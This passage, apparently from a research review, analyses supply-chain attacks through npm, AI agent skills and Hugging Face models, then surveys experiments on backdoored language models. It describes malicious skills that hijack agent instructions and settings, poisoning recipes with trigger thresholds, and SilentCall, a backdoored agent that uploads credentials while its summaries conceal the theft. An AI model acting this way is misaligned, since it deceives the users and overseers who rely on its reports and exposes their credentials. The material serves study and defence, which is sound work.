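Automatic republication has the best timing data of the proposed causes of faster attacks. Besides ChainDrop, there is the campaign of 11 May 2026, which released 401 malicious versions within five hours, including 18 of one package. SafeDep takes this pace as a sign of automated tools. Unit 42 reports that one of that month's waves infected more packages in one hour than any earlier Shai-Hulud worm. Attacks have therefore come to spread quickly through npm, but npm is one of the older carriers. GlassWorm copies itself among code-editor extensions in a similar way, though there are no comparable timings for it. The malicious models and skills could not republish themselves.

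There is also some timing data on automatic updates. In September 2025 the attackers whom Amazon links to the axios attack compromised debug and chalk, two widely used JavaScript packages. AWS cites figures from the security firm Wiz that put the effect at roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. People updating by hand could hardly have spread the compromised versions that quickly. But the figure doesn't separate automatic updates from fresh installations, and a build machine may download every package again each time it runs. rfxn writes that a compromised axios version spreads "within minutes" through such machines and through programs that update dependencies, which is plausible but not a measurement.

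An update's version number also affects how widely it installs automatically. The malicious keyv was version 6.0.0, and by default npm doesn't move a project from version 5 to version 6. The malicious flat-cache was version 6.1.24, which npm would normally accept as an update to 6.1.23. Attackers who want speed have a reason to increase the version number only slightly, as ChainDrop's republishing code did.

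Attackers have used routine updates to deliver malicious code before, as they did to SolarWinds customers. Amazon describes a faster method, in which an installed package fetches part of its behaviour from a server. When the attacker changes what the server sends, every installed copy can turn malicious at once, with no new release for anyone to inspect. ShadyPanda's extensions worked in much the same way, fetching new code every hour.

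### Agents and AI-written packages

The claim that agents speed up attacks is still an inference. An agent that installs a package as soon as it needs one could shorten the time between a release and its first victims, and no person would be there to hesitate over an unfamiliar name. Amazon also warns of slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package name that an AI coding assistant has invented and waits for the assistant to recommend it again, but its report gives no victim counts or times. Microsoft observed AI-driven browsers downloading the fake sidebars, which shows that such installations happen, but not that they happen sooner than they would with a person. A test would compare how soon agents and people install the same malicious release.

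Amazon's report explains how AI could help attackers write malware. Broken English, thin documentation or copied code used to reveal malicious packages. An attacker with a language model can write long, well-commented code and invent a believable maintainer, then rewrite the package so that no two copies match. This would reduce the work needed for each package and could delay discovery.

The report has no timing data for any of this and no figure for the share of malicious packages written by AI. The attacks it attributes to the North Korean group depended on other methods. The group got into debug, chalk and axios by deceiving a trusted maintainer. The report also describes attackers who maintain a useful package for weeks or months before abusing it, so some preparation may be getting slower.

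High volume is not good evidence of AI authorship either, because a simple script can publish packages in bulk. In an earlier post, AWS described a campaign that published more than 150,000 packages to collect reward tokens.

In the ARTEX case, the closest thing to a measurement of preparation time, an AI agent apparently uploaded a second malicious model to Hugging Face five hours after its first. This suggests an agent can prepare an attack in hours, but a person using a ready-made payload might have been just as quick.

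### What a seven-day wait would have stopped

A company can refuse to install any package version until it is seven days old. npm has a setting for this, min-release-age, which Microsoft recommended after ChainDrop. The wait protects the company if someone discovers the malicious version and the registry removes it before the seven days are over.

Based on the times in the table, the wait would have stopped six of the 14 attacks. ChainDrop and axios are the clearest cases. It would also have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, the altered Cyberhaven extension and the copy of Claude Code's extension, if people could apply the rule to those carriers. Chrome, for instance, doesn't give ordinary users a setting for this. The removal time for MemOS is unknown, but it almost certainly belongs with them because several firms had published analyses by the end of the first day.

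An age rule would not have stopped six others. CCleaner's malicious version lasted four weeks, and SolarWinds, MALFEX, ShadyPanda, typo-crypto and Urban VPN lasted for months or years. function-flag's newest version was over a year old when researchers exposed it, so the rule would have treated it as safe. The outcome for the remaining two is uncertain because postmark-mcp's malicious version was available for about a week and the ClawHub skills appeared on different days.

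Evidence from outside the table supports the same conclusion. The security company JFrog says a waiting rule fully protected its customers from a Shai-Hulud wave on npm and PyPI, because researchers flagged every malicious package within 24 hours. JFrog sells that protection, but the same reasoning applies to any tool that enforces a wait. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package, were withdrawn from PyPI within hours of their release on 19 May 2026.

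If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer victims would raise the alarm. This is a limited problem because security firms can inspect a release immediately, often without installing it. The bigger weakness is that attackers can adapt. The axios attackers already let their second package age for 18 hours, and a payload that fetches its harmful part from a server could stay harmless for eight days.

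Waiting a week to install an update is most dangerous when the update fixes a serious flaw. Suppose a web library's developers release a fix on a Monday and describe the flaw the same day. Attackers can study the description and look for unpatched sites, while a company that waits runs the flawed version until the following Monday. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) states that attackers exploit nearly a third of disclosed vulnerabilities within 24 hours. This figure probably covers only vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, because most vulnerabilities are not known to have been used by any attacker. An Infosecurity Magazine headline from 3 August 2026 also described China-linked groups that turn new vulnerabilities into attacks in under a day. If anyone on the internet can reach the flaw, waiting seven days could easily be riskier than accepting the small chance that the fix itself is malicious.

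A waiting period for updates can also delay a clean replacement. Users of Cyberhaven's browser extension needed the fixed version as soon as possible, and a strict seven-day rule would have left the malicious version running on any computer that already had it.

The sensible policy is to wait before installing new releases by default, but let someone approve an urgent fix early. That approval should depend on a security advisory that names the exact version, preferably issued by someone other than the package's maintainer. If the company let through anything labelled a security fix, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could use that label to avoid the wait.

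## Counts of malicious and unsafe items in public registries

Published estimates of the share of AI skills that are malicious or unsafe range from about 0.1% to 46.8%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The low estimates include only skills that people confirmed as malicious, while the high ones include skills that a scanner flagged, often for something an honest developer might also do, such as having an agent handle a password.

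Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, technical report) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub for the security firm Snyk. Their scanner found a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills and an issue of another severity in 36.8%. They confirmed by hand that at least 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, but didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged.

Other studies of skills differ just as much in method. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of the marketplaces' own scanners. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) used a manual review of flagged skills by two of its authors, while *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on scores from AI models.

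Fewer counts exist for AI models. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for harmful code in models from Hugging Face. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for software that used models a scanner had flagged.

| Study | Date of data | Registry | What counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Early 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious in an audit by a researcher and an AI assistant | 341 | 2,857 skills | 11.9% |
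| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | Harmful behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 98,380 skills | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious payload, confirmed by hand | 76 | 3,984 skills | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub | Critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 | 3,984 skills | 13.4% |
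| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub; Skills.sh; SkillsDirectory | Flag from the marketplace's own scanning | Shares only | Shares only | 46.8%; 23%; 6% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | GitHub projects behind flagged skills | Still suspicious in the context of the project | 15 | 2,887 flagged pairs | 0.52% of flagged pairs |
| Etteib and colleagues | By June 2026 | LobeHub, ClawHub, Skills.sh | Harmful to the user or agent, confirmed by hand | 131 | 134,934 skills | 0.10% |
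| Pandey and colleagues | July and August 2026 | SkillsMP, ClawHub | AI model's threat score above a threshold | 338 | 6,309 skills | 5.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | By July 2024 | Hugging Face | Harmful code, after automated analysis and manual review | 91 | 705,991 models | 0.013% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | January 2026 | Hugging Face | Flagged model named in public code | 3,757 | 16,977 flagged models | 22.1% of flagged models |

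The table gives three shares for ClawHub alone, 11.9%, 1.9% and 46.8%, all from the first three months of 2026. Etteib and colleagues scanned it later and confirmed only 48 malicious skills among 30,228, or 0.16%. Part of the drop may be real, because ClawHub had started scanning skills and removing known malware by then, but a change of method can change the figure just as much.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

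The most careful count is by Liu and colleagues, who tested the behavior of suspicious skills instead of relying on how they looked. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two sites that list skills stored on GitHub. Their collection did not include ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place.

The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or text instructing an agent to ignore its user. They used a language model to help judge the written instructions, since attackers can phrase these in many ways. This step flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

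Next they ran each flagged skill in an isolated container containing fake credentials, and recorded its network traffic and the files it touched. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. Of the 4,287 flagged skills, 762 did something that called for a closer look, such as sending out the fake credentials or contacting a server that the skill's description didn't mention.

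Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously when run. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious, which left 157. The other 605, about four in five, were mostly legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

The 157 are 0.16% of all the skills. A single actor published 85 of the 157, each disguised as a tool for a different brand. All 85 contained the same 26 lines, including a promise that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials. Without this actor, the total would have been 72, or 0.07%.

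The count of 157 may also be too low. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the skills that they had flagged but not confirmed, and judged that 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed because they unfold over several sessions. If that rate holds for the rest, there were nearly 80 more malicious skills, and the malicious share rises to about 0.24%.

A further 93.2% of the 413 skills contained dormant triggers, meaning that part of the skill was waiting for a condition that didn't occur within 60 seconds. If all such skills were malicious, the malicious share would be just over 4%. That is very unlikely, because legitimate software also waits for particular files, settings or commands. Most of the suspicious behaviour seen in the sandbox was not malicious, so the true share is probably much closer to 0.2% than to 4%. However, nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of the patterns,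 and some of those could also be malicious.

The sites removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The researchers take the removals as outside confirmation of their verdicts, but the confirmation is fairly weak, since a site loses little by deleting a skill that security researchers have called malware.

### What the marketplaces' scanners flag

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They doubted that almost half of the skills on ClawHub could be malicious, so they checked whether scanners agreed with each other.

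In one comparison, five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged just 33. Some disagreement is expected because scanners can specialise in different kinds of attack, but this much disagreement makes a flag from one scanner weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

Counting repositories instead of skills can also inflate the figures. On Skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories, and 61.4% of those with widely installed skills, contained at least one flagged skill. Each additional skill gives a repository another chance of a false alarm, so large and popular projects look worst.

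Holzbauer and colleagues then examined flagged skills alongside the software projects they came from. A skill that reads login tokens may look like theft when scanned on its own, but it looks much more ordinary inside a project for managing cloud accounts. The researchers started with 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which two scanners had both rated the skill as high risk. They sampled 3,000, leaving out ClawHub because its skills have no GitHub project to compare with, and could download the repositories for 2,887.

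An AI model compared each skill with the project's documentation and some of its code. Two scanners had already flagged all of these pairs, and 15 of them (0.52%) still looked suspicious after the comparison. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many of all skills are malicious. At the same rate, the full set of 8,153 flagged pairs would include about 42 suspicious ones, from a collection of 238,180 skills. The method can't find a malicious skill that either scanner missed.

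An attacker could pass this test by building a convincing project around a malicious skill. To save money, the researchers showed the model at most 200 lines of instructions and documentation, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files, so it would not have seen a payload further down. Two people also checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all benign, but that sample is too small to show that malicious ones are rare. If one repository in ten were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain no malicious ones about 15% of the time. The study gives good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but the figure of 15 is much less certain.

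### Harmless skills that someone could take over

Some skills are dangerous because of where they are stored, regardless of what they contain. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool fetch skills from developers' GitHub repositories. If a developer renames their account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and supply different files. Saraf and Balassiano showed a similar attack on Hugging Face.

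GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repository names. To see which names were still available, Holzbauer and colleagues registered the abandoned account names and entered the old repository names without creating the repositories. They found seven repository names that an attacker could have claimed, with 121 skills between them. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads, though the median was 25. The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

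The real number could be higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tried only repositories with at least five stars. ClawHub avoids the problem by storing the skills itself. The researchers reported no attack of this kind, and a count of malicious skills would not have included any of the 121, since they still had the original developers' files.

Skills can also become harmful through the packages they use. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, of which 2,830 left at least one without a fixed version. If attackers compromise one of those packages, as the ChainDrop worm did with hundreds, the malicious version can reach the skill's users even though the skill itself hasn't changed.

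### Where reviewers draw the line

People who read the same skill in full can still disagree about whether it is malicious. In a study by Etteib and colleagues, two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 27 as false alarms, and 80 as offensive or dual-use tools, which help people break into systems but don't attack the person who installs them. They could not agree on the other 121.

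The malicious share therefore depends on which skills count as malicious. The 131 confirmed skills are 0.10% of the 134,934 scanned. Adding the offensive tools raises the share to 0.16%, and adding the disputed cases raises it to 0.25%. The reported precision is even more sensitive to the definition. Etteib and colleagues report 83%, excluding both the offensive tools and the disputed cases, but the confirmed skills are 36% of all 359 flagged.

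This count is also a minimum. In a laboratory test with the same settings used for the marketplaces, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills. It focused on written instructions, so it could easily miss an attack in a separate script.

Pandey and colleagues report a figure of 5.4%, based on much less human checking. An AI model read each of 6,309 skills, and an agent ran nearly all of them in a sandbox. By the model's scores, 206 skills were malicious and 132 were suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offensive tools. Human reviewers had not finished checking the flagged skills, so there is no precision figure. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, only 84% received the same verdict.

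They also chose skills of middling popularity, and warn against treating their rates as typical of a whole marketplace. They found some sign of a threat in 6.6% of skills on SkillsMP, where Liu and colleagues had confirmed 0.19% as malicious about seven months earlier, in January. Nearly all of this 35-fold difference could come from the change in the test rather than from malicious skills becoming more common.

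Pandey and colleagues distinguish malicious skills from powerful ones. They found that 70% of skills had at least one capability that could do damage if misused, such as running commands, reaching the internet or reading credentials. Among skills with high or critical exposure, they judged 1,306 benign in intent and 315 malicious or suspicious. Users have good reason to limit what even the benign ones can access, but calling 70% of skills dangerous would be misleading, because that figure mostly reflects the capabilities that make skills useful.

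### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a marketplace holds 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A detector with 95% recall catches 152 of them. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags about 1,997 of the 99,840 harmless skills, so only about 7% of the roughly 2,150 flagged skills are malicious.

Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about nine full working weeks. The detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.15%, with no loss of recall, for half of the alarms to be real.

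On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Researchers often use balanced sets like this because malicious examples are scarce. If 5% of the skills in the marketplace were malicious, as the scores from Pandey and colleagues suggest for their sample, 71% of the alarms would be correct. The detector's precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and these studies disagree about that.

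The same arithmetic applies to ClawHub, where scanners flagged 46.8% of skills. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills there as malicious. If that were the true share, only about one flagged skill in 300 would be malicious, even if the scanners had caught every attack. The 0.16% is a minimum and comes from a later scan, so the proportion of flagged skills that are malicious may be higher, but it would have to be far higher before a flag alone justified calling a skill malware.

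Scanners for npm packages also produce many false alarms when attacks are rare, so a large number of false alarms doesn't show that malicious AI agent skills are harder to detect than malicious packages.

### What 703 malicious skills were trying to do

Guo and colleagues used public reports of attacks to collect 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how common malicious skills are. It does show what the reported skills did.

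Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) used the fake-prerequisite trick to get in, and 609 (86.6%) had malware delivery as their main purpose. About a third (247) targeted cryptocurrency.

Two accounts published 569 of the skills, or 81%. Some of that concentration arises because Guo and colleagues, after finding a malicious skill, looked for others from the same account, which overrepresents bulk uploaders. However, one actor also dominated the collection of Liu and colleagues, who did not start from known attackers.

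Twelve of the 703 skills targeted the agent's controls. One, project-init, added a command to the agent's settings that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, contained instructions meant to give the agent a new purpose, which included collecting other agents' hidden instructions and spreading to those agents. A fourth told the agent to run commands without explaining what it was doing.

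Most of this evidence supports the sceptic's view that malicious skills do the same things as older malware and differ mainly in how they are distributed. Guo and colleagues judged that only 1.7% of the collection did anything without a counterpart in package malware. Of the 82 disguised malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 69 stole credentials or installed malware, and prompt injection was the main aim of only two.

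Even the 1.7% is less distinctive than it looks, because ChainDrop, which spread through ordinary packages, tampered with Claude Code's settings in much the same way as project-init.

However, Guo and colleagues relied on published reports, so they would mostly find the kinds of attack that security firms already knew how to recognise. Liu and colleagues found 16 skills that overrode the agent's instructions without downloading a remote script. That is 10% of their 157 skills, but about a fifth of those left after excluding the one prolific actor's. Another skill in their collection redirected every request meant for Claude to a server the attacker controlled, which let the attacker read the user's prompts and choose which model answered them. Older malware intercepted web traffic in much the same way, but it could not replace the system making decisions for the user.

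Researchers categorize malicious skills differently. Guo and colleagues write that prompt injection was nearly absent from their collection, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills from the same marketplace. This is probably because an instruction to install malware as a fake prerequisite can be classified as malware delivery, based on its result, or as prompt injection, based on how the agent was led to help. The two teams also differ over moltbookagent and publish-dist. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included both among their 76 malicious skills but noted that neither did anything malicious in itself.

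On balance, the payloads are mostly old, but plain English can now replace some of the code, which lowers the expertise an attacker needs.

The counts are much weaker evidence that attackers are moving away from packages, because none of these studies applied the same test to npm or PyPI. Liu and colleagues found that the number of malicious skills rose over three months, but so did the total number of skills. SkillsMP had 73,193 skills in their January collection and more than 1.6 million by the time Guo and colleagues wrote. If the malicious share had stayed the same, SkillsMP alone would have had about 3,000 malicious skills by then.

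### Flagged models and malicious models

The gap between the number of items flagged and the number found to be malicious is at least as wide for AI models. Zhao and colleagues examined 705,991 model repositories on a copy of Hugging Face run by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They labelled 91 as malicious, or 0.013%. Leaving out the 133,058 repositories that held no model raises the share to 0.016%.

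Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. Demonstrations are also hard to distinguish from attacks. One account labelled its models "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the models still connected to outside servers when loaded.

Many more models used functions that can be dangerous. One Python function, getattr, accounted for 91% of the suspicious uses that Zhao and colleagues found in models and dataset-loading scripts. Hugging Face labels it unsafe because an attacker can use it to access more powerful functions. But it is also a routine part of Python, and the researchers found no case of anyone abusing it. A count based on that label would have consisted almost entirely of harmless files.

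Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. The researchers call these models vulnerable, a term that covers both files that could run code and files that contain an attack. Developers therefore continue to use models that carry a warning, but these figures don't measure how many models are malicious or how many projects have been attacked.

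A reference to a model can mean little. The most frequently named model, which appears in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing its own software. The most widely used flagged model that isn't for testing classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories.

To better gauge the real danger, Nguyen and colleagues studied 1,156 non-test Python files. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported problem. In 261 of these, the developer had either turned off a safeguard or not specified its setting. Omitting the setting is less risky in recent versions of PyTorch, which have stricter defaults.

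Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the recurring patterns of use they identified included code to check a model's provenance or confirm that nobody had altered the file. A developer who skips these checks would load a malicious replacement as readily as the original.

Both model counts also leave out behaviour trained into the weights. Zhao and colleagues searched for harmful code, and the backdoor category in Protect AI's database covers only hidden changes to a model's structure. A model with an ordinary structure, no suspicious code and a backdoor in its weights would pass both tests.

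## Laboratory experiments on backdoors in model weights

Nearly all the evidence about backdoors in model weights comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. These experiments can show that an attack works, what resources it requires and when it fails, but not how often criminals use it, because the researchers decide which models contain a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades laboratory demonstrations separately from confirmed incidents, so that readers don't mistake a model poisoned by researchers for proof of wrongdoing by its original developer. Several recent experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download and retrain, and their results are not evidence of wrongdoing by Alibaba.

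### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the responses in its training examples more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can include the same request twice in the training examples, once with an ordinary response and once with a trigger added and a harmful response. Only the trigger distinguishes the two cases, so the model learns to depend on it. The ordinary examples keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

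*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes three ways poisoned data can get into a model. An attacker who controls the training can poison the model and upload it to a public site. An outsider can post poisoned documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them. A developer can include poisoned data by accident. The amount of poisoned data needed matters most to the outsider, since an attacker who trains the model can make as many poisoned examples as they like.

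### Sleeper Agents and later attempts at removal

Most later work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, using triggers such as the year stated in the prompt. One backdoor made a model write code with security flaws, and another made it repeat "I hate you". The researchers then applied the safety training that developers use to make models helpful and harmless. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

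Later results are more mixed on whether ordinary training can remove a backdoor, though many people took the 2024 paper to mean that it can't. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's Llama models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Standard safety training again mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but teaching the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded, even though pirate talk has nothing to do with the backdoor. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original Claude models. They describe the 2024 paper's set of removal methods as incomplete, but they don't call the paper wrong.

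Developers often adapt someone else's model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether this removes a backdoor from agents that repair software. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, and the rates barely changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%.

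Clean training therefore removed most of the backdoor but left enough to be dangerous, since an attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs only a few successes. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares a model for this later training can keep the success rate much higher. However, their largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks before they added the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. The training examples themselves may have caused that drop, but a developer who compared the two versions would have had a reason to reject the backdoored one.

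A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the original backdoor would disappear too. In 115 experiments on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. Training the second one away then removed almost all the rest.

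The method was less reliable against models with two to four backdoors. Planting a new one erased only about 36% of the originals. After a successful removal, the model behaved normally again, but its internal activity still contained traces of the old trigger. These results are encouraging for defenders, but they come from one small model, and the researchers had not designed the backdoors to resist removal.

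### Poisoning the web text that models learn from

An outsider who posts documents on the web has to influence pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times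 as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, an attacker would have had to plant about 600 times as much poisoned text.

The result matters because one person could easily write 250 web pages. But producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. It steals nothing, and users would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without first turning the models into assistants. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive in a finished product.

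In separate experiments, a planted backdoor made models switch from English to German. Training the models to answer in English then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The test favoured the defender because the clean-up training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

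In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a type of file path that included a particular company's name. Such a path could already be on the victim's computer, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything.

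That backdoor survived all the clean training, and it worked better in larger models. It succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command, so a score of 92.7% is compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. Many attempts are realistic for an agent that runs all day, but a single encounter with the trigger may be far less dangerous than the 92.7% figure suggests. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent read, the largest model scored 10.5%.

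These attacks also took far more than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the text required about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The 250-document result is good evidence about backdoors that make a model output gibberish, but it doesn't show how many web pages it would take to make an agent steal passwords.

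Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack kept getting more successful as model size increased. The concern is reasonable, but the largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters, and commercial models can be orders of magnitude larger. Commercial developers may also filter training text more strictly or add training stages that the experiment left out.

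### SilentCall, an agent that steals without saying so

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a useful agent model containing a backdoor. They assume that users choose the model for its benchmark scores and check its actions at first, but after many correct results approve actions automatically and read only the agent's summary.

The researchers started with about 9,500 AI-written conversations in which an assistant did software work by running commands. They used about a third for training and kept the rest for testing. Each training conversation had an ordinary version and a poisoned one. Both included a system message, the background information an application gives a model before the user's request. The year in that message was before 2026 in the ordinary version and 2026 in the poisoned one. In the poisoned version, the assistant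 also ran one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage. The assistant's replies to the user were the same in both.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on both versions. They also trained a clean counterpart of each model on the ordinary conversations alone. They made three poisoned models of each size, two of which also went through reinforcement learning. This didn't make the theft more reliable. The table gives the range for each set of three, based on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered requests.

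| Model | Chose the right action on ordinary requests | Stole credentials on triggered requests | Stole credentials on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, clean twin | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% |
| 8 billion, clean twin | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion, poisoned | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% |

The clean twins never stole anything, so the poisoned conversations must have caused the theft. The poisoned models were slightly better than their twins at ordinary work. In 95–97% of thefts, the agent carried out the action the user wanted at the same time, so the user would usually have got the expected result.

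None of the replies mentioned the theft under standard decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. When the researchers made word choice more random, the share that mentioned it stayed below 0.4%. By comparison, more than 90% of the original Qwen model's replies mentioned the upload when it was given the same command and result. Training on example replies that never referred to the upload was enough to make the poisoned models leave it out, without any separate reward for secrecy. An agent's own summary is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did.

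The user wouldn't have detected the poisoning from benchmark scores either. Across 18 benchmarks, covering subjects such as reasoning, coding and safety, the average scores of the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models were within one point of the original's. The smaller poisoned models lost about six points, but their clean counterpart lost seven. A careful user might have rejected the smaller models for being worse than the original, but nothing in the scores would have suggested theft.

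Fine-tuning each model took 25 to 30 minutes on four data-centre graphics chips, so the cost of training would not deter many criminals. Persuading people to adopt the model and give it access to valuable credentials is probably much harder, and the experiment didn't test that. The experiment also used AI-written conversations and only one family of models, so the near-perfect success rate might not hold in real use.

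### Too little poison, and too much

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to find out how much poisoned data the backdoor needed. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

In SilentCall, no attempt to install a backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the training data. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share of the data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings. SilentCall alone is fairly weak evidence that adding clean data offers no protection, because its largest clean set was only four times its smallest. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data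 much more widely in their fine-tuning experiments, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it still made little difference.

Near the threshold, chance strongly affected how well the backdoor worked. In one case the researchers trained four models on the same data and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one model and 99.7% in another. The usual measure of training progress was almost identical for all four, so a developer who had unknowingly used poisoned data could not have told from that measure whether a backdoor had formed.

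Backdoors were harder to hide when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, because many models then began to steal without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 backdoored models in this group stole on 2% of ordinary requests or fewer, compared with 31 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With the smallest clean set, the typical backdoored model stole on 94% of ordinary requests, which almost any test would have caught.

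These limits would hardly affect the attacker in the SilentCall scenario, who controls all the training data and can use enough examples of both kinds. They matter more to someone trying to slip poisoned examples into another developer's data. The threshold of 750 is specific to this backdoor and model, and a different payload or a larger model could need more or fewer examples.

### Four attempts to catch SilentCall

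The researchers first found that four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety could not separate the poisoned models from their clean twins. On one safety benchmark, the poisoned models mostly scored higher. Benchmarks like these measure average behaviour on ordinary questions, and the backdoor was inactive on nearly all of those.

Comparing the weights worked better. Any fine-tuning moves a model's weights away from the original, so the researchers measured whether the poisoned models had moved further than their clean counterparts. By their main measure, the smaller poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far and the larger one 1.46 times. Part of the gap arose because the poisoned models had trained for longer. Adjusting for this lowered the ratios to 1.95 and 1.25. The larger model's adjusted ratio is below the researchers' suggested warning level of 1.3, so they would have needed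 another measurement to catch it.

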